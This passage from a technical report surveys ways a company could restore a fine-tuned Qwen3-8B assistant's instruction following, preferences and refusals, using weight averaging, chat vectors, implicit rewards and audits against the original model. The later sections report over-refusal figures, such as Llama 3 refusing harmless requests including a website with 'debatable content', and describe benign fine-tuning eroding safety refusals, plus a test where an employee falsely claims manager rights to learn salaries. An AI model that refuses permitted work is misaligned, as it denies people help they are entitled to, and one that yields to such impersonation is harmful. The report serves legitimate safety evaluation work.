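A simple model shows why a partial update can keep a larger share of the new learning than of the damage to old abilities. Suppose the loss on old abilities is lowest at the original weights, the loss on the new material is lowest at the trained weights, and both are quadratic in between. An update applied at strength $\lambda$ then keeps $2\lambda - \lambda^2$ of the new learning and causes $\lambda^2$ of the damage. Half strength would keep 75% of the learning and cause 25% of the damage, and a strength of 0.3 would keep 51% and cause 9%.

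The drilling study fits this pattern. Guerra and colleagues scored answers by how similar they were in meaning to reference answers. The base-trained adapter scored highest at a strength of 0.3 in Qwen (71.9%, compared with 68.8% at full strength) and 0.4 in Llama (68.5%, compared with 63.2%). Adapters trained on the base model also outscored those trained directly on the assistant at every checkpoint. The researchers chose the strengths using the same test questions they report, which makes the results look better than they should. Each question also came with the relevant passage, so the test measured reading more than memory, and it did not cover general abilities.

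Scaling down the chat vector instead of the update has the opposite effect and can change behavior abruptly. After Huang, Li and colleagues added the full vector to one of the Chinese models they tested, it gave only 21% of its answers to safety prompts in Chinese, because Meta's chat model mostly writes English. Halving the vector raised that share to 99.9%, but the model's rating fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and its rate of unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Halving the vector worked well on all these measures when they fine-tuned the model on Chinese instructions first.

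Other updates need more than full strength. Nutter and colleagues trained base models on chats containing bad medical advice, which makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. The assistant gave such answers 0.13% of the time with the update at full strength, 15.8% at three times that strength, and 15.0% after direct training. If the company trains on questions and answers in chat format, it may have to scale the update up. Trying ten strengths takes no extra training, so the company can measure IFEval and handbook accuracy at each strength and choose one.

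### Rebuilding the assistant with an open recipe

The company could also skip Alibaba's post-training and apply a public recipe to its updated base model. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether new knowledge survives such post-training in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on six billion tokens of web pages from after each model's cutoff date, then ran the supervised and preference stages of Tülu 3 on both the updated and the unchanged versions. All of this ran on one machine with eight H200 processors.

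After supervised fine-tuning, the updated models still answered more questions about recent news correctly. Preference tuning then raised OLMo 2's score further but slightly lowered Llama's. Two models are too few to tell whether the difference comes from the model family.

The study's conditions were easier than the company's. Only 30–40% of the addresses in the new web data had never appeared in an earlier crawl, so much of the training repeated old material, which amounts to replay. The company's handbooks contain no such repetition. Even with it, OLMo 2 7B got 9.3% of the older true-or-false questions wrong after previously answering them correctly, while it newly answered 26.0% correctly. At this stage, the study measured only knowledge, not how well the rebuilt assistants followed instructions.

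A rebuilt assistant would differ from the one the company lost. Tülu 3's examples and preference pairs would shape its tone, what it refuses and when it uses lists. It would probably not keep Qwen3-8B's thinking mode or tool-call format. Staff would notice the change even if its IFEval score were excellent.

An assistant rebuilt from the base model could also be much weaker than the original. When Nutter and colleagues post-trained Qwen3-14B's base model on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering, it averaged 38 on knowledge, IFEval and tool use. Alibaba's own assistant averaged about 81 on the same kinds of test. Tülu 3 is a larger and more careful recipe, so the gap should be smaller, but starting from the base model still doesn't guarantee a good assistant.

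Computing cost is a lesser obstacle. The table gives rough estimates for an eight-billion-parameter model on A100 processors running at 40% of their peak speed. All of them leave out the training on the handbooks, which every route needs:

| Route | Tokens | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the chat vector | None | Almost none |
| On-policy distillation, 100 steps with 500-token answers | 13 million | about 4 |
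| Self-generated replay, 100,000 conversations | 43 million | about 12 |
| Open recipe, one pass through a supervised set like OLMo 2's | 1.3 billion | about 140 |

At the 2024 prices used earlier for generating replay data, 140 hours cost about $240. Further passes, preference tuning and reinforcement learning would add to this. Repeating a leading developer's post-training would take far more compute. Jindal and colleagues estimate that one pass through an instruction dataset for Llama 3 would take 205 billion tokens, about 160 times as many as the 140-hour run, although they assume that every example is the maximum length.

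The larger burden of an open recipe for the company is the staff time needed to evaluate an unfamiliar assistant on everything its employees do. Adding the chat vector takes so little effort that it makes sense to try it first, and an open recipe can start from the result. Lin and colleagues found that further fine-tuning raised even the badly mismatched OLMo 2 combinations from under 20% to nearly 79%, three points higher than fine-tuning the final checkpoint alone achieved.

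### When there is no base model

Some developers release only the assistant. Without the base model, users can't compute the assistant's chat vector or train an update on the weights from before post-training. An earlier post-training checkpoint is a poor substitute, since the Olmo 3 adapter trained on the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint did about as much damage as the one trained on the final assistant.

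Averaging still works because it needs only the original assistant and the damaged one. In the drilling study, adapters trained directly on the assistants lowered both models' scores when applied at full strength. At partial strengths, Qwen's average score was higher than the untouched model's, and Llama's was only slightly lower. Averaging also recovered some of the losses in the Indian-language repair described earlier, though much less than distillation did.

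An update learned on an older assistant may also work on a newer one. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0's assistant on Turkish and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1's assistant, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%. This avoids repeating the training, but it does not prevent forgetting, because the update still comes from training an assistant directly.

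The company can also still use replay and distillation from the original assistant, since neither needs a base model. It would have to apply an open recipe to either the damaged assistant or another developer's base model, and the latter would mean giving up Qwen3-8B.

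## Restoring preferences and refusals without the preference data

Most of the evidence so far concerns knowledge and instruction following, which are fairly easy to test. The company also wants its assistant to admit when it isn't sure and to refuse to help an employee forge a contract. Developers teach much of this behavior with preference data, which is harder to replace than example answers.

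### What samples leave out

Suppose an employee asks "Can we end the Northgate contract early?" A model could answer "Possibly. It depends on the break clause, so check with the legal team" or "Yes, you can." A preference pair would contain both answers and the grader's choice between them. Samples from the original Qwen3-8B show only how it answers now, not which alternatives the graders saw or whether they rejected the short answer for being wrong or for being curt.

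Rejected answers carry useful information. In *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained small models to match a preference-tuned teacher on both preferred and rejected answers. Models trained without the rejected answers won only 38–40% of comparisons against models trained on both. Relatedly, Shenfeld and colleagues note that inferring a reward from examples of good behavior requires strong assumptions, because many different rewards could explain the same examples.

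Comparing the original assistant with its base model recovers some of the information in the missing preference data. Post-training favored the answers to which the assistant assigns a higher probability than the base model does.

### The implicit reward

For a single prompt $x$, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the model $p$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

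where $r$ is the grader's score and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the checkpoint at which the stage began. Now define a model that multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it above turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, so the best possible model is $p^*$ itself. If training reached that optimum, the released assistant is $p^*$, and

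$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues used this result in 2023 to derive Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

With the base model as $p_{\text{ref}}$ and invented log-probabilities, the two answers about Northgate might compare like this:

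| Answer | Original model | Base model | Log ratio | Implicit reward at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Possibly. It depends…" | −18 | −26 | +8 | 0.8 |
| "Yes, you can." | −9 | −12 | +3 | 0.3 |

The original model is still about 8,000 times as likely to write the short answer word for word as the cautious one, partly because the cautious answer is longer and could be worded in many ways. But post-training made the cautious answer about 3,000 times more probable and the short one only 20 times. The ratio therefore favors the cautious answer, though a modest set of samples would probably never contain that exact wording.

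The unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the company compares them. It doesn't cancel between prompts, so the company can't use the ratio to tell whether an answer about contracts is better than an answer about holidays, or whether either is good enough. The company also has to guess $\beta$, which changes the size of the reward gap but not the ranking. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap is 0.5, and the standard model of preferences predicts that a grader would choose the cautious answer 62% of the time. The figure would be 92% if $\beta$ were 0.5.

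### The wrong starting point and the wrong lessons

The formula requires the checkpoint from just before preference training. Alibaba published only the base model and the finished assistant, so the ratio between them would reflect both the graders' preferences and everything else post-training changed, including whether the model replies to users.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this substitution hurts performance in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on two puzzle games, then used the ratio to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. In the game Sokoban, with the true starting checkpoint as the reference, the ratio picked a successful attempt every time. With the pretrained base model as the reference, it beat a random choice by only 4.1 points. A reference made by averaging the weights of the base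 and final models closed about 60% of the gap. In the other game, where moves sometimes fail by chance, all three references did about equally well. They also acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check whether a released model is close to the optimum that the formula assumes.

Even with a perfect reference, the company would recover only what the model learned in training, including any bad habits. If graders favored long or flattering answers, the ratio will also score those answers higher. It can even reflect labeling errors. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) randomly assigned the labels in a preference set and found that DPO still fitted them almost perfectly, while a separate reward model stayed close to chance.

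The ratio is also sensitive to wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained six language models on the same preference pairs in two ways, once as implicit reward models and once with a separate output for the score. They then measured how often each picked the better of two answers:

| Test answers | Implicit reward | Separate reward model |
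|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training pairs | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |

In a simpler test, the models learned to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. When the same answers were paraphrased, the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time, while the separate reward model was always right. Raising the probability of particular words can lower the probability of other words with the same meaning. The company should therefore write each answer in several ways and check that the ranking holds before trusting a ranking like the one for Northgate.

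### When the ratio adds something to distillation

Distillation from the original model already uses this reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, and *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) both rewrite the distillation loss as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{orig}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

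Minimizing the left side is the same as maximizing the implicit reward while staying close to the base model, with the two goals weighted equally. A company that did this would get the original Qwen3-8B back and lose what the model had learned from the handbooks.

The ratio becomes more useful if training instead holds the model close to the base version that has learned the handbooks. The optimum is then

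$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{updated base}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{p_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This method transfers alignment through a ratio of probabilities, whereas the chat vector transfers it through a difference in weights. The models therefore need compatible tokens but not matching weights. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) relies on this to align a large model with the ratio from a small one. For the company, adding the chat vector takes much less compute, so the ratio is mainly worth trying if the chat vector fails.

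Yang, Liu and colleagues also varied the weight on the reward. They used reinforcement learning to make a mathematics specialist from Qwen3-4B, then distilled it back into the starting model. The specialist averaged 46.0% on four competition tests, and the student reached 46.5% with ordinary distillation. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.25 brought the student to 48.0%. A weight of 1.5 could make training unstable, perhaps because the student exploited tokens with extreme ratios. Someone restoring an assistant has little reason to use a weight above 1, since that would exaggerate the original's caution and verbosity along with its skills.

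### Results with preferences and agents

Two 2025 experiments used the ratio to transfer preferences themselves. Gao and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B before and after DPO and used the ratio between the two to train Llama 3.2 1B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversations out of 10, the small model scored 3.88, compared with 3.40 when it trained directly on the preference pairs. The starting checkpoint mattered here too, since models trained without it won only 32–46% of comparisons against those trained with the full ratio.

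*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started with a Llama 3 model that had been preference-tuned in English, and used no preference data in other languages. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt in Spanish, Russian, German, French and English. The paper used the ratio to score each answer against the English version of the prompt, then paired the best answer with the worst as new preference data. These choices matched GPT-4o's 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A conventional reward model matched 63% of the time, but the test used only 100 pairs per language, too few to show that the ratio was better. After two rounds of training on the new pairs, the win rate on general requests rose by an average of 12.7 points, or 6.0 after correcting for answer length. Some of the gain therefore came from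 longer answers, even though the method penalized length.

This company could use a similar procedure to turn its staff's requests into preference pairs without graders. But if a third of the labels are wrong, it would need many pairs and would have to check the result carefully.

Oh and colleagues applied the ratio to released models that use tools. When an assistant acts on a tool's output, chance affects what happens next, and the ratio no longer equals the reward. They prove that it still measures how much better an action is than the average action at that point. They had each model attempt every task eight times and used the ratio to choose one attempt. Across four benchmarks, this raised the success rate from 33.1% to 38.8% for a small Gemma 4 model and from 54.7% to 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. Choosing with the best of three trained reward models gave 33.6% and 54.9%. On one benchmark,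 however, a single attempt that always took the most likely token did better than the attempt chosen with the ratio. These tasks have clear outcomes, so success on them is only indirect evidence that the ratio captures tone or judgement.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Refusals are the best-studied part of this problem. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning chat models on ordinary instruction data could unintentionally weaken their refusals. Later studies have found the same with other models and kinds of data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school word problems, and both became substantially less safe, though training on harmful material reduced safety more. Both models date from 2024, so this result is weaker evidence about the newest assistants.

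Models that stop refusing harmful requests often seem to keep the underlying ability. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training on harmless data suppressed refusals in three models that accept speech, but the models could still detect harmful requests. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model that has lost its safety behavior relearns it much faster than it first learned it. Both findings suggest that a small repair could work, as when ten examples restored Llama 2's refusals.

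### Repairs and their side effects

Safety is usually measured by how often a model complies with harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A fair test also has to count refusals of harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured both rates in 21 models and found almost no correlation between them (−0.03), so neither can substitute for the other. Llama 3 8B complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests but refused 11.1% of harmless ones. In one case it declined to build a website because the site would feature "debatable content".

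The simplest repair is to mix public safety examples into the new training data. According to *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), earlier work found that this reduces harmful answers but that too many such examples cause needless refusals. In the paper's own experiments, models trained on code, German summaries and science questions in turn showed an increase in needless refusals. Their scores on the new tasks stayed about the same, so tracking only those scores would have missed the problem.

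*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested a method that stores earlier examples with the model's predictions on them and trains the new model to match those predictions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this method also reduced compliance with harmful requests and increased needless refusals.

Public examples also teach a model someone else's standards for when and how to refuse. Zheng and colleagues instead had the original Llama 2 write the ten refusals for their repair. They then trained the damaged model on these refusals for ten passes. Its rate of safe responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0% to about 99%.

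In principle, a developer could compute the weight difference from safety training alone and add it to a damaged model. Outsiders rarely have the checkpoints needed to do this, but they can add the whole chat vector, which includes the refusals along with everything else, as Huang, Li and colleagues did with their Chinese version of Llama 2.

| Repair | Harmful compliance | Needless refusal |
|---|---|---|
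| Public safety examples | Fell | Rose if there were too many examples |
| Stored examples and predictions (*Unforgotten Safety*) | Fell | Rose |
| Ten refusals by the original model (Zheng and colleagues) | From 100% to about 1% | AdvBench can't show it |
| Chat vector (Huang, Li and colleagues) | About a fifth of the rate with Chinese fine-tuning instead | The test counted only unsafe answers |

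The two most impressive figures therefore come with no evidence about the side effect. Zheng and colleagues' repair set seems especially likely to cause it, because every example was a refusal.

A more balanced set would pair each harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar words. For example, the company could ask the original Qwen3-8B how to forge a supplier's signature and how to tell whether a signature is genuine. The original would presumably refuse the first request and answer the second, and the company would train on both replies. This should restore the original's boundary between what it refuses and what it answers, including any needless refusals.

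### Honesty, tone and conflicting instructions

An assistant can do well on IFEval and on both refusal measures and still have lost much of what made it trustworthy. After training on the handbooks, it might invent a clause instead of answering that the handbooks don't cover a question. The company's own accuracy test would miss this if every question in it has an answer in the handbooks. It would also miss new overconfidence unless it compares how sure the answers sound with how often they are right.

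Conflicts between instructions are another gap. The company's system message might forbid the assistant to reveal salaries, and an employee might then claim to be a manager and ask what a colleague earns. IFEval excludes contradictory instructions, so it can't show whether the assistant still gives the system message priority. Tone is even harder to test, because a reply can be correct and well formatted but still slightly rude.

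The company can test for each of these only because somebody thought of them. A developer can at least consult its training data and its written specification, if it has one, to see what it meant to teach, but an outsider has neither and can't know what is missing from the list. A broad indicator, such as Nutter and colleagues' measure of how firm a model's preferences are, may show that something has changed, but not what.

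### The original model as a standard

The company arguably doesn't need a list, because it still has the original Qwen3-8B. It can send the same requests to both models and look for differences. For example, it can notice that one reply is ruder than the other without having defined politeness in advance.

This is the best audit available to an outsider, and it can be more precise than reading replies side by side. For the two answers about Northgate, the base model gave the cautious answer a log-probability 14 below the short one's, and post-training narrowed the gap to 9. If the gap in the damaged model is 13, it has lost four-fifths of that shift towards caution. The company can repeat this with hundreds of pairs that it writes itself, in several wordings, without asking anyone to grade them.

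Even two samples from the same model differ, so the company should first compare the original model with itself to measure how much disagreement is due to chance. Many of the remaining differences will be intentional. In the earlier examples, the log-probability of the new handbook fact "sixty" changed by 2.9, while that of the unwanted opening "The" changed by only 0.8. Sorting differences by size would rank the intended change above the damage, so the audit should mostly use requests unrelated to the handbooks.

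The comparison also covers only the requests that somebody tries. If the company tests 300 randomly chosen requests and finds no harmful change, the true rate among such requests could still be about 1%. At that rate, an assistant that handles 10,000 requests a week would give about 100 bad replies a week. Long conversations are harder to compare, because after a few turns each model is responding to its own earlier replies. The company can replay a fixed conversation to both models, but then it doesn't see how the conversation would have gone with the new model's own replies.

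Agreement with the original doesn't prove good behavior either, because both models may share a fault. The audit also requires access to the original. The company can store Qwen3-8B's weights indefinitely, but once an API provider retires the old model, a customer who fine-tuned through the API can compare only against saved answers.
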